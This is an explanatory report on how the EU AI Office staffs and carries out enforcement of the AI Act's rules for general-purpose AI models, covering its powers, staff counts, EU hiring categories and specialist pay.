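# Technical staffing of the EU AI Office and its scientific panel of independent experts

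## What the AI Office supervises and what skills the work takes

The European AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models, the large models behind chatbots, coding assistants and many other products. It is part of the European Commission, the EU's executive. The rules for these models come from the AI Act, the EU's regulation on artificial intelligence, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by demanding documents, testing models, requiring changes and imposing fines. This work requires people who understand how companies build, test and secure the models. The office looks for them among its own technical staff and outside the Commission, including on a scientific panel of independent experts.

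### Place in the Commission and main dates

The AI Office has no legal existence separate from the European Commission. Article 3 of the AI Act, in the Commission's online text, defines the office as a "function" of the Commission, and any reference to the office elsewhere in the Act counts as a reference to the Commission. The Commission therefore holds every power that the Act gives to "the AI Office".

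The Commission created the office within its department for digital policy, the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology (DG CNECT), through the *Commission Decision of 24 January 2024 establishing the European Artificial Intelligence Office*. The decision took effect on 21 February 2024, and the office began work in June. According to Table.Media's *AI Office* (2024), the Commission formed it by restructuring an existing directorate, with Lucilla Sioli at its head. The decision provided little new money for staff. Permanent officials had to come from staff already working on AI in DG CNECT or redeployed within it, subject to the yearly allocation of posts. Money for other staff came from the Digital Europe Programme, an existing EU funding scheme.

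The European Commission's *European AI Office* page lists six units, plus a lead scientific adviser and an adviser for international affairs. Two of the units are mainly responsible for enforcement against model developers. Under the plan described in Law Society Gazette's *EU's AI office to employ more than 140* (2024), the regulation and compliance unit contributes to investigations and sanctions, while the AI safety unit looks for systemic risks in models and ways to reduce them. The other four units cover excellence in AI and robotics, innovation and policy coordination, AI for societal good, and AI in health and life science. A headcount for the whole office therefore includes many people who never examine a frontier model.

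The duties of model developers began on 2 August 2025, a year before the powers to enforce them. Developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market when the duties began. During the first year, the AI Office received information from developers and held what the Commission calls technical compliance dialogues about how to assess and reduce risks. The European Commission's answer on *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes these dialogues as still its first tool of choice after 2 August 2026, with the formal powers in reserve if dialogue is not enough. The dialogues also take expertise, because officials need to understand a developer's account of its own tests to discuss them usefully.

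Article 88 gives the Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models and requires it to entrust the work to the AI Office. National authorities supervise most AI systems, meaning finished products that combine a model with other components such as a user interface. In July 2026 the European Parliament and the Council transferred supervision of some of these systems to the AI Office through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. Under the amended Article 75, the office alone supervises systems whose maker also developed the underlying model, typically a company's chatbot built on its own model. Exceptions include products under certain EU safety laws and systems of law enforcement and border authorities. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* also dates this wider remit to 2 August 2026, so the office's work on models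 and its work on systems expanded on the same day.

### Which models fall under the rules

Article 3 defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks", and can be built into other companies' products. The definition excludes models still in research or prototyping before release. The European Commission uses the amount of computation spent on training as a practical indicator. Its *General FAQ* on the guidelines for general-purpose models sets the threshold at 10^23 floating-point operations for a model that can generate language, or images or video from text. A floating-point operation is a single arithmetic operation, such as one multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions.

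The provider, the company or body that develops the model and places it on the EU market, has to draw up technical documentation, give information to firms that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models have to do only the last two, unless the model carries systemic risk.

Most of the technical work depends on the concept of systemic risk, which the Act defines as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models". The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the models reach so many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society at large. It must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain". The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024)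 gives weapons development, loss of control over a model and large-scale disinformation as examples. High-impact capabilities are those that "match or exceed" the capabilities of the most advanced models. The standard therefore rises as the best models improve, so somebody at the AI Office has to know what those models can currently do.

Under Article 51, a model enters the systemic-risk class if it has high-impact capabilities, evaluated with "appropriate technical tools and methodologies, including indicators and benchmarks", or if the Commission designates it as having equivalent capabilities or impact. The Commission may do this on its own initiative or after a warning from the scientific panel. To make the first criterion workable, the Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities, unless the provider shows otherwise, once its cumulative training computation exceeds 10^25 floating-point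 operations, a hundred times the indicator for a general-purpose model. A processor carrying out 10^15 operations a second would need about 317 years to reach 10^25, while ten thousand in parallel would need under twelve days.

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will, so the AI Office needs someone who can check an estimate of training computation and spot when a provider has missed the deadline. A provider can also contest the classification, but *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) explains that its argument must then concern the model's capabilities. If a provider submits low benchmark scores, the reviewer has to decide whether the model is weak or the company tested it with little effort, since either can produce the same scores. The Commission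 must also amend the threshold when better algorithms or hardware make that necessary, which requires staff who follow the research.

Article 55 also requires providers in the systemic-risk class to evaluate their models with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. These providers must also assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Most of the relevant providers have signed a voluntary code of practice that spells out these duties. According to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that publishes a guide to the Act, the Commission intends to focus its supervision of signatories on whether they follow the code. Much of the daily work is therefore reading what companies have written about their own safety measures.

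### Requests for information

Article 91 lets the Commission request the documentation that providers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The AI Office may first open a structured dialogue with the provider. In a formal request, the Commission must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information it requires, set a deadline and mention the fines for supplying "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information". The Commission may also send a request if the scientific panel asks for one and gives good reasons.

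Meeting the duty to specify takes technical as well as legal skill. A vague request is likely to produce a long and useless answer, and an official can only ask for the right test logs or internal risk assessments after working out that such records probably exist and why they matter.

Somebody then has to read the reply critically. If a safety report concludes that a model gives little help to a person trying to make a biological weapon, a competent reader will ask which version of the model the company tested and whether its trained refusals were active. If they were, the test may have measured the model's willingness to answer more than its knowledge. The reader will also ask what tools the model had, how many attempts the testers allowed, and what they compared the results with. Asking these questions doesn't require access to the model, but it does require experience of running such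 tests, because the weak points of an evaluation often lie in choices that the report mentions only briefly. The reader also needs this experience to detect an incomplete or misleading answer, for which the company can be fined.

### Evaluations and access to models

Article 92 allows the AI Office to evaluate a model itself after consulting the AI Board, the body of member state representatives that advises the Commission on the Act. The Office may do this to assess compliance when the information gathered under Article 91 is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks at EU level, in particular after a warning from the scientific panel, and on this ground the article does not require the Commission to request information first. The Commission may ask for access through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send queries to another,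 or through other technical means, including source code.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) clarified how deep that access can go. It is dated 20 July 2026 and entered into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves took effect. It allows the Commission to request the model's weights, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that are enough to run it. Access may extend to the infrastructure hosting the model, and to inspecting and modifying the system's state while someone interacts with it. It may include every level of access that the provider's own employees have.

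These rights are strong on paper, but much of the work falls on whoever uses them. The decision requesting access must specify the technical means, tools, components and conditions, and it may set minimum requirements for performance, latency (the delay before each answer) and throughput (the volume of answers in a given time), so whoever drafts it must already have designed the evaluation. Running a model through long software tasks thousands of times needs far more throughput than a questionnaire, and a team that underestimates this may find its access too slow to finish the test. Running the evaluation takes engineers who can operate a frontier model, write the software around it, get the model to perform at its best and judge whether a difference in scores is more than chance. Evaluating biological or chemical risks also takes specialists in those fields.

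The work requires security expertise for two reasons. First, Article 55 makes cybersecurity one of the provider's duties, so somebody must be able to judge a claim such as "no outsider could copy these weights" by examining who holds access, how the company manages its credentials and what happened when testers tried to break in. Second, evaluators become a security risk once they have employee-level access. The implementing regulation therefore requires the Commission to check the information security of any outside expert before appointment. It also lets the Commission make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, as far as the integrity and confidentiality of the evaluation require it, and an engineer has to confirm that the logging is off. A provider that could see the test questions could prepare a later model for them.

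### Corrective measures

Once the Commission has found a problem, Article 93 allows it, where "necessary and appropriate", to request that a provider comply with the general duties in Articles 53 and 54, take measures to mitigate a systemic risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that fails to comply with such a request can be fined.

The Commission may request mitigation only where an evaluation under Article 92 "has given rise to serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. Suspicion from reading documents is not enough. An AI Office that could not carry out or commission a credible evaluation would therefore also lose the power to request mitigation, leaving it with dialogue, fines or the far heavier step of restricting the model.

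Providers can also offer commitments, and the Commission may make these binding and close the matter. Someone has to predict whether the commitments would work. If a company proposes a filter that blocks dangerous requests, for example, the assessor needs to know how easily users could get around it. The implementing regulation lets the Commission reopen proceedings if the measures prove ineffective or the provider breaks its commitments, so someone also has to keep checking.

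In urgent cases, the Commission can order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, including keeping a model off the market. It must have a prima facie finding of an infringement, and there must be a risk of serious damage to health, safety or other public interests. Staff may have to reach a defensible view without time for a full evaluation.

### Fines and the legal case

Under Article 101, the maximum fine for a provider of a general-purpose model is 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies when turnover is above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million.

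The Commission must find that the provider intentionally or negligently did one of four things: infringed the relevant provisions of the Act, failed to answer a request for information properly, failed to comply with a requested measure, or refused access for an evaluation. The Future of Life Institute argues that the first ground probably also covers procedural duties such as notifying the Commission of a model. A flat refusal to hand over documents or grant access is fairly easy to prove, and lawyers could do most of the work. Proving that a company assessed its risks inadequately is much harder, because the Commission has to establish what adequate practice was at the time and what the company knew or should have known.

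The procedure gives the provider good opportunities to challenge the technical evidence. The Commission must send its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages, excluding evidential annexes. The provider's outside lawyers and technical experts may examine the Commission's file under confidentiality terms, although they cannot see internal documents of the Commission and the scientific panel. The Court of Justice of the European Union can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. An evaluation meant to support a fine therefore has to withstand scrutiny from the provider's experts and from judges with no background in machine learning. The evaluators need to record their methods so that others can check them, and the lawyers need to understand the results well enough not to overstate them. They have at least some time for this, because the Commission has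 five years from the conduct in question, and investigative steps such as an access request restart that period, normally up to a limit of ten years.

No single profession covers this range, and the Commission draws on its own employees, contractors and independent experts. The AI Office has more than 140 employees, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*, though only some of them are technical. For contract work, the Commission's FAQ on the Act mentions a call for tenders on AI safety, with a separate part on evaluating AI agents, which are systems that carry out actions as well as produce text. The independent experts are chiefly the members of the scientific panel, whom the Commission may appoint directly to evaluate a model on its behalf.

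## Who counts as technical staff, and how the numbers have grown

In the summer of 2026, officials and journalists gave figures ranging from 36 to 145 for the size of the team behind the AI Office's new powers. The figures differ mostly because they cover different groups: everyone in the office, staff working on the AI Act, the AI safety unit, or staff with technical backgrounds. They are vaguest for staff with technical backgrounds, who make up most of the people able to judge a model evaluation.

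### Four counts of one office

At the end of July 2026, a Commission official put the whole office at 145 staff in six teams, according to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026). The European Commission's page about the office lists administrative assistants, lawyers, policy specialists and economists alongside technology specialists. *The European AI Office*, an article on the EU's open data portal, data.europa.eu, described a team of "more than 100 experts" in mid-2025, but that figure covered all six units, so it is not a count of technical staff alone.

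The number of staff who work on the AI Act depends on how that work is defined. A common estimate adds together the staff of the two units mainly responsible for enforcement. The official told Soares that the regulation and compliance unit had 34 people and the AI safety unit 38, for a total of 72, or half the office. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* gave a total of 71 for the two units in the same week. Not all of these people work on general-purpose models, since the Act also covers matters such as labelling AI-generated images.

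Figures for the AI safety unit alone range from 36 to just over 40 staff. The higher figure comes from a written reply that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, gave in June 2026 to Piotr Müller, a Polish member of the European Parliament. Müller had asked how many officials worked on advanced models and whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office work on AI safety* (Pisonero Hernández) reports her answer that the office had more than 140 staff, including over 40 in the AI safety unit. On 28 July, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gave 36 for what its summary calls the "evaluation unit", almost certainly the same unit.

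The figures 140, 40 and 36 are therefore compatible. The office has more than 140 people, while 40 and 36 are both counts of the AI safety unit, made some weeks apart. A few arrivals and departures would explain the difference, as would including vacant posts in only one of the counts. Stan's headline is misleading because it presents one unit as the whole enforcement team and leaves out the lawyers and policy staff who would build a case. Chloé Touzet of the nonprofit SaferAI told Soares that "only about 35 people work on enforcement", which is roughly the size of either unit alone and half the size of the two together.

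Virkkunen also said that a majority of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The unit has just over 40 people, so that means at least 21, or about one in seven of everyone in the office. The true number may be much higher, and other units, such as the one for AI and robotics, probably employ technical people too.

### Background, job title and task

Technical staff can also be defined by job title rather than background. The Commission recruited 27 "technology specialists" for the office in two rounds in March and July 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. This number is more precise than Virkkunen's "majority", but it counts hires, some of whom may have since left. At least two members of the office moved to the UK's AI Security Institute in 2025.

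Some hires are technical by any definition, including two named by Transformer. Jan Brauner, the safety unit's first staff member, is a researcher who came from the University of Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Friederike Grosse-Holz came from the UK institute. Other hires are harder to classify. For enforcement, it is most useful to count staff as technical if they spend their working time producing or judging technical evidence about models and can do so without a colleague's help.

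After two years of reading safety reports, a lawyer who drafts technical questions in the compliance unit may know to ask for the number of attempts per test question and the exact version of the model. The lawyer counts as technical staff if they can then find a flaw in the tests alone, but not if they need an engineer to judge whether the tests were any good, even if the well-drafted request saved the engineer time. A list of degrees or job titles wouldn't show who has this ability.

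A person with a doctorate in machine learning who manages files is the opposite case. In the Commission, managing a file means tracking a dossier's deadlines, consulting other departments and writing briefings for superiors. Such a person has a technical background, probably works in the safety unit and may even hold the title of technology specialist, but does not evaluate models. The expertise is still useful, because a specialist will notice a weak claim in a document that a generalist would miss, and in an emergency a manager could move this person to an evaluation. But it loses value if the person goes several years without running an experiment. Virkkunen's majority could include many such people or hardly any.

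The AI Office's count of its own technical staff excludes scientists at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's in-house science service. They may test AI models full time and are Commission employees, but they work in a separate department. The count also excludes staff at ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Pisonero Hernández notes that ENISA supports both the AI Office's department (DG CNECT) and its dedicated cybersecurity unit. The count therefore understates the expertise the office can draw on, though people in other bodies have their own priorities and managers.

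A count of the office's staff by unit can miss Alessandro Abate, an Oxford professor whom the Commission has appointed as the office's chief scientific adviser, because his post is outside the six units.

Skills also differ among people who are clearly technical. A cybersecurity specialist can judge whether a company protects its model weights well, but may never have had to get a model to perform its best in a test. Virkkunen said that cybersecurity is an especially common technical background in the unit, but this does not show how many people there could run a full evaluation.

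### From a plan for 100 to a staff of 145

Early staffing figures for the office were plans, though later reports sometimes present them as headcounts. At the start of 2024, the Commission expected to need about 100 people and planned to recruit 80 from elsewhere and transfer 20 from its own departments, according to Euronews (2024). By the end of May, it was announcing that the office would have more than 140 staff from its first day in June, Law Society Gazette reported at the time, but the office took about two years to reach that size.

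In December 2024, Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament who had helped negotiate the AI Act, counted about 85 staff at the AI Office, of whom only around 30 were working on implementing the Act. He complained in *Getting serious about AI rules* (Voss, 2024) that the Commission had promised 80 additional staff for this work a year earlier but seemed to have spread its people across other tasks, such as international coordination and AI for societal good. Voss was campaigning for a bigger office, so he had a reason to choose a low count, but his total is consistent with the figure of "more than 100" for mid-2025.

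By the autumn of 2025 the office had more than 125 staff and planned to recruit another 35 by the end of the year, according to Transformer, which would have brought the total to at least 160. At the end of July 2026 it had 145, an increase of fewer than 20 in about ten months. Either recruitment fell well short of the plan or departures offset much of the hiring.

The most recent figure for the safety unit is about 40 people, from a *New York Times* report of 27 September 2026 that *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) summarised in October. The unit had therefore not grown noticeably since Virkkunen's reply in June.

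| Date | Whole office | Narrower count | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | About 100 (plan) | | Euronews |
| May 2024 | More than 140 (plan) | | Law Society Gazette |
| December 2024 | About 85 | About 30 on the AI Act | Voss |
| Mid-2025 | More than 100 | | data.europa.eu |
| Autumn 2025 | More than 125 | 27 technology specialists recruited in 2024 | Transformer |
| June 2026 | More than 140 | Over 40 in AI safety, most with technical backgrounds | Pisonero Hernández |
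| 28 July 2026 | | 36 in AI safety | Stan |
| 30 July 2026 | 145 | 38 in AI safety, 34 in regulation and compliance | Soares |
| 27 September 2026 | | About 40 in AI safety | Uuk |

The office grew by about 70% between Voss's count and the end of July 2026. The number of people working on the AI Act seems to have grown faster, from about 30 to 72, but this comparison is rough because Voss did not explain how he arrived at 30, although he did single out the compliance and safety units as needing more people.

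### Where the posts come from

Most of the office's first staff transferred from elsewhere in the Commission. Lucilla Sioli, its head, had been the Commission's director for AI and digital industry, and Kilian Gross, who took over the regulatory unit, had run AI policy work in DG CNECT, according to Agence Europe's *Two positions still to be filled on Commission's AI Office* (2024). The two posts still empty in June 2024, chief scientific adviser and head of the AI safety unit, were also empty in the autumn of 2025. Transfers bring in people who know how the Commission works, but rarely people who have tested frontier models, because few Commission departments had reason to employ them.

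New posts need money from the EU's annual budget, which the European Parliament and the Council adopt within a long-term plan. The Commission told Euronews in early 2024 that it did not count on additional financing for the office under the 2021–2027 plan. Any growth before 2028 therefore has to come mainly from shifting money within existing programmes.

Permanent officials fill posts in the establishment plan, the list of permanent and temporary posts that the budget authorises. The Commission can also use money from a spending programme to hire external staff, including contract agents, who are Commission employees on fixed-term contracts, and national experts seconded by their governments. The AI Office's external staff are funded from the Digital Europe programme, so hiring more of them can mean less money for AI projects.

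### The 53 posts and the 38

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus on AI, the law that widened the AI Office's remit to certain AI systems. The financial statement attached to the proposal, in the version that the Council of the EU published, puts the new work at 53 full-time equivalents, a unit in which two half-time employees count as one. The Commission would cover 15 of them by moving existing staff and 38 with new posts. *EU's AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* (Bertuzzi, 2025) had reported earlier that month that the office planned to hire another 53 people, but that number includes the 15 full-time equivalents covered by existing staff.

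The 38 new posts are therefore part of the total of 53. A footnote in the statement also mentions 48 "additional" posts, for 43 contract agents and five seconded national experts. These 48 are all the external staff that the new work requires, including ten whom the office would redeploy, so only 38 of the posts are new. Adding five redeployed officials to the 48 gives the total of 53.

The 38 additional employees mentioned in news reports of July 2026 are the same posts as those in the financial statement. Soares wrote that the Commission had proposed them to "efficiently exercise the new enforcement tasks", which is the statement's wording. The AI safety unit also had 38 people at the time, but this is a coincidence. Politis reported that the Commission expected about 40 more positions across the compliance and safety units during 2027. These are probably the same posts, with the number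 rounded.

The 38 new posts still depended on the 2027 budget, according to Soares, although ABC News' *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026), an Associated Press story, described the EU as "now expanding" the office with 38 people who would begin monitoring companies. The Commission had originally planned to have the extra staff sooner, since the financial statement includes six months of pay for external staff in 2026. The law was published in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026, according to MediaLaws' *Digital Omnibus legislative tracker*, and the office took on the new tasks nine days later without the additional posts.

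The statement budgets about €4.9 million for the pay of the 48 external staff in 2027, or roughly €101,000 each. The Commission intended to take the money from Digital Europe's budget for AI.

The statement does not separate technical posts from the others, so it is unclear how many of the 53 are technical. It does describe the ten redeployed external staff: five have legal and procedural expertise, three would set up and run a sandbox, where companies can test AI systems under supervision before release, and two with IT and administrative profiles would manage case-handling software. The two IT posts are another example of why background is a poor measure, since an IT specialist who maintains a case register has technical skills but not the ones needed to evaluate a model.

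The tasks are the only indication of whether the five officials and the 38 new posts are technical. Some tasks, such as examining training data and source code, assessing risks and supervising tests in real-world conditions, require technical people. Others, such as handling complaints and imposing penalties, are mainly legal work. The new posts will probably be a mix of technical and legal roles, especially as the Commission has advertised contract positions in both the compliance unit and the safety unit.

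The Commission justified all 53 posts by the supervision of AI systems and the sandbox, not by the evaluation of general-purpose models. The two kinds of work overlap, since model developers built many of these systems on their own models, and testing a chatbot also provides information about its underlying model. But the Commission also wrote that existing staff levels were sufficient only for the office's previous tasks. If supervision takes up most of the new staff's time, the office could gain 38 employees and have hardly any more capacity to evaluate models.

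## Hiring machine-learning specialists under EU staff rules

The Commission plans to fill its new enforcement posts mainly with contract agents, whose pay follows a table common to all EU institutions. Machine-learning specialists can also join the AI Office as permanent officials, temporary agents or seconded national experts. Their category determines how long they can stay, what they earn and whether they can lead a team.

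### Four ways to join

Officials hold permanent posts, normally obtained by passing an open competition, and most of the Commission's managers are officials. Under Article 29 of the EU's Staff Regulations, when a post falls vacant, the Commission first considers officials and people who have passed a competition. It turns to outsiders only if none of them is the best fit. The AI Office applied this rule when it advertised for a team leader in its compliance unit, in the vacancy notice *Make a difference* (European Commission, 2025).

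Temporary agents fill vacant posts for a limited time or do highly specialised work. Under the same notice, an outsider's first contract lasts one to three years, and the Commission can extend it once, by up to two years. The usual starting grade is AD5, the entry level for graduates. The Commission can offer AD6 or AD7 if the profile, the labour market and the candidate's experience justify it, and AD8 only in "very exceptional circumstances". The team leader needed at least five years of legal experience, four of them in a leading or coordinating role. The Commission advertised the post at grades up to AD12, but an outsider could not enter above AD8.

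The Commission can hire contract agents to add capacity in specialised fields where it has too few officials, even when it has no authorised posts to fill. Those in the AI Office can stay for six years at most. Function group IV, the highest of the four groups for contract agents under the staff rules, covers advisory and technical work supervised by officials or temporary agents. A contract agent may therefore know much more about frontier models than the supervisor who has to approve their analysis.

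Seconded national experts remain employees of their home administration, which keeps paying their salary while the Commission adds allowances. They assist Commission staff and cannot hold management posts. In a July 2024 letter to national administrations, the European Commission (2024) invited applications for 20 such positions in the AI Office: six for technology specialists and seven each for legal officers and policy specialists.

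The pay in the table below comes from the Official Journal of the European Union's *2025 Annual Update of the Remuneration and Pensions* (2025), which sets salaries from 1 July 2025.

| Category | Length | Basic monthly pay | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official | Permanent | €6,153 (AD5) to €25,986 (top of AD16) | Can manage units and directorates |
| Temporary agent from outside | One to three years, plus up to two | €6,153 (AD5) to €8,911 (AD8) on entry | Can lead a team |
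| Contract agent, function group IV | One year at first, six at most | €4,449 (grade 13) to €9,335 (top of grade 18) | Works under supervision |
| Seconded national expert | One year at first, with extensions of up to four | Paid by the home administration, plus allowances | Assists Commission staff |

### The 2026 call for contract agents

In the summer of 2026 the European Commission published *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), a call for people interested in working on enforcement, with a deadline of 8 September. The call covered the roughly 40 posts planned for 2027, all for contract agents. The posts depended on that year's budget and on the EU's long-term budget for 2028–2034, and the Commission reserved the right to postpone or stop the recruitment.

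The European Parliament gave its final approval to the 2027 budget on 25 November 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *EU boosts 2027 budget to €211.5b, with key research, energy focus* (2026). That removes one obstacle to hiring, although the Commission can still change how it allocates posts. The next long-term budget also matters because it begins in 2028, when most people who join during 2027 will need an extension to their one-year first contracts.

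The call covers four profiles: technology specialists, legal officers, operations specialists and paralegals. The Commission did not say how many of each it wants, so the number of new technical staff is unknown. The operations specialists would track deadlines, prepare briefings and organise meetings with companies. If the Commission hires enough of them, its engineers could spend less time managing files and more time testing models.

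Technology specialists would develop benchmarks, run evaluations, work with lawyers to investigate possible infringements, and follow technological developments. The Commission lists ten kinds of technology specialist. Three concern how companies build and run AI: machine learning, software engineering, and infrastructure such as chips and data centres. AI safety specialists would test models, try to break their safeguards or study their inner workings. Security specialists would examine how well companies protect model weights and how much AI helps attackers. Risk-area specialists would bring knowledge of a particular danger, such as biological weapons, cyberattacks, manipulation or loss of control.

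The other four kinds are auditors, forecasters, technical project managers, and social scientists who study AI's effects. Some of them could work for years as "technology specialists" without judging a model evaluation.

The Commission also relaxed its requirements for technical applicants. In March 2024, it asked technology specialists for a master's degree in a relevant field and at least one year of technical experience, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The AI Office is hiring*. Under the 2026 call, they need no specific degree or minimum experience, although the general rules for function group IV still require at least three years of completed university study. An engineer with only a bachelor's degree could therefore apply in 2026 but not in 2024. Legal officers still need either a master's degree and two years of relevant experience or a bachelor's degree and three years.

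All applicants must be EU citizens, know one official EU language thoroughly and have a satisfactory knowledge of another. The language rule probably excludes few machine-learning specialists, because most researchers in the field work in English, which is an official EU language. It is a bigger obstacle for an Irish applicant who speaks only English than for a Polish or Spanish applicant who also speaks English.

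### From application to contract

Before the Commission will consider a machine-learning engineer for a contract agent post in function group IV, the engineer must register with the European Personnel Selection Office (EPSO), which organises recruitment tests for the EU institutions. EPSO keeps a permanently open list of profiles for contract agents, and the engineer must apply for at least one in that function group.

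The engineer then fills in a separate online form for the AI Office and chooses one of the four profiles. Someone who is both a security researcher and a lawyer has to pick the profile that interests them most. The application includes a CV and a motivation letter, which the heads of the two units and their superiors can read.

After the deadline, the Commission stores applicants' forms in a database and searches it whenever a position becomes vacant. It may then invite the "best matches" to a test, an interview or both. The test, known as EPSO CAST, consists of multiple-choice questions on a computer. Applicants can express interest before taking it. They must pass it before the Commission can hire them, but passing does not guarantee a job.

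This part of the procedure seems to have changed little in two years. The 2026 call still describes the database as a list of people who want to work for "the Platforms directorate", a different part of DG CNECT. The 2024 call contained the same phrase. The Commission probably reused a template written for another team.

If the interview goes well, the engineer supplies diplomas and character references and must satisfy the rules on conflicts of interest. A Finnish man must also have fulfilled his military service obligations. The Commission then sets the grade according to experience and offers a first contract of one year, which begins with nine months of probation.

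The 2024 round gives some idea of how long the process takes. The Commission opened its call on 7 March, according to ERA Portal Austria's *European AI Office seeks technology specialists* (2024), and closed it on 27 March. It planned interviews from late spring and expected the first people to start in the autumn. The European Commission's *Job opportunities at the European AI Office for Legal and Policy backgrounds* (2024) reported that recruitment from this call was still under way on 12 December, more than eight months after the deadline. At the same pace, the Finnish engineer could still be waiting in May 2027.

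The Commission advertises some vacancies separately from the pool. In the same summer, its *Legal Officer in the Directorate-General for Communications Networks, Content and Technology* (2026) advertised a single post in the compliance unit, with a deadline three weeks earlier. A separate call lets a unit describe exactly the person it needs, but applicants have to watch for several notices.

### What a specialist earns

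A contract agent's starting grade depends mainly on years of experience. AMLA, the EU's anti-money-laundering authority, hires under the same staff rules. In function group IV, it starts people with less than five years of experience at grade 13 and those with five or more at grade 14. People with more than 17 years start at grade 16, according to euemployment.eu, a private guide to EU jobs. The Finnish engineer would therefore start at grade 14, with a basic salary of €5,034 a month.

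The Commission adds an expatriation allowance of 16% for an engineer who moves to Belgium from another country. It then deducts social contributions and an EU tax, which replaces national income tax on the salary.

| Monthly pay in Brussels, grade 14, no children | Amount |
|---|---|
| Basic salary | €5,034 |
| Expatriation allowance | + €805 |
| Pension contribution (13.1%) | − €659 |
| Health, accident and unemployment insurance | − €116 |
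| EU tax and levy | − about €315 |
| Net pay | about €4,749 |

The net figure comes from AMLA's salary examples for Frankfurt. The EU multiplies pay in Germany by 1.027 to reflect local prices, so dividing by 1.027 gives the amount for Brussels. The tax in the table is the total deducted minus the other deductions. The same method works with the Barcelona examples in *Remuneration* (2025) from Fusion for Energy, the EU body that manages Europe's contribution to an experimental fusion reactor. Both sources give about €4,220 net for an expatriate in grade 13, rising to about €5,307 with one child.

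The pension contribution rose to 14.1% of basic salary on 1 July 2026, which costs the engineer about €50 a month before tax. Union Syndicale (2026), a trade union for EU staff, expected a pay rise of more than 3% at the end of the year, backdated to July. That would add at least €150 to the monthly basic salary, so net pay should still go up.

The engineer would take home about €57,000 a year from a gross salary of about €70,000, including the expatriation allowance. Michael McNamara, an Irish member of the European Parliament who worked on the AI Act, told Transformer that people in almost any other sector would consider the office's salaries good, but that they don't compete with what AI experts can earn. Transformer reported that technical workers at top AI companies can easily get pay packages of $1 million or more. Even $1 million is about twelve times the engineer's gross salary. Such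 packages often include company shares, but no plausible fall in their value would close the gap.

András Baneth, a consultant on EU staffing, blamed the EU's rigid pay scales for the Commission's difficulty in attracting people from industry. The scales reward years of experience far more than rare skills. A researcher who designed evaluations at a leading company for three years would enter at grade 13, the same as any other graduate with three years of relevant work. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, can compete more easily for specialists because it has been able to pay above typical civil service levels.

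Part of the gap results from the Commission's choice of contract. A temporary agent at AD7 has a basic salary of €7,876, 56% more than a contract agent in grade 14, and the rules allow hiring at AD7 when the labour market justifies it. The Commission could therefore pay some specialists much more without changing the law. However, it would need authorised posts for them and would have to consider officials and successful competition candidates first.

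### Hires and departures

Two recruitment rounds in 2024 brought in 27 technology specialists. The July round was probably the call for seconded national experts, which had only six technical posts. If so, at least 21 of the 27 came from the March call for contract agents. The Commission turned to legal and policy officers in December 2024 and offered the lawyers contract-agent posts too (European Commission, *Job opportunities within the AI Office*, 2024).

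Besides Brauner and Grosse-Holz, the safety unit's early hires included Simon Möller, who came from Google. Because so few people can do this work, the office can lose much of its experience in a particular kind of test when staff leave, as some did for the UK institute in 2025.

The six-year limit on contract agents will force more departures. An agent who started in the autumn of 2024 will have to leave by the autumn of 2030 unless they obtain another kind of post, for example by passing a competition to become an official. By then the Commission will have paid to train them, and AI companies and their consultants will have good reason to hire them because they know how the regulator works.

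### The two vacant leadership posts

The AI Office opened without a head of its AI safety unit or a lead scientific adviser. The Commission expected to announce both appointments in summer 2024 at the earliest, according to Agence Europe. Table.Media's *Executive Moves* (2024) repeated a report that the unit would be headed by Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament. He did not get the post, which stayed empty for about 18 months.

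Matthieu Delescluse now heads the unit. *Matthieu Delescluse appointed AI safety head in EU Commission's AI office* (Bertuzzi, 2025) made his appointment public on 19 December 2025 and described him as having two decades of experience in digital policy. He will know how to get a decision through the Commission, which matters a great deal in enforcement. His policy background also made it more urgent to fill the scientific post, because the unit's technical staff still had no senior scientist to settle disputes about methods.

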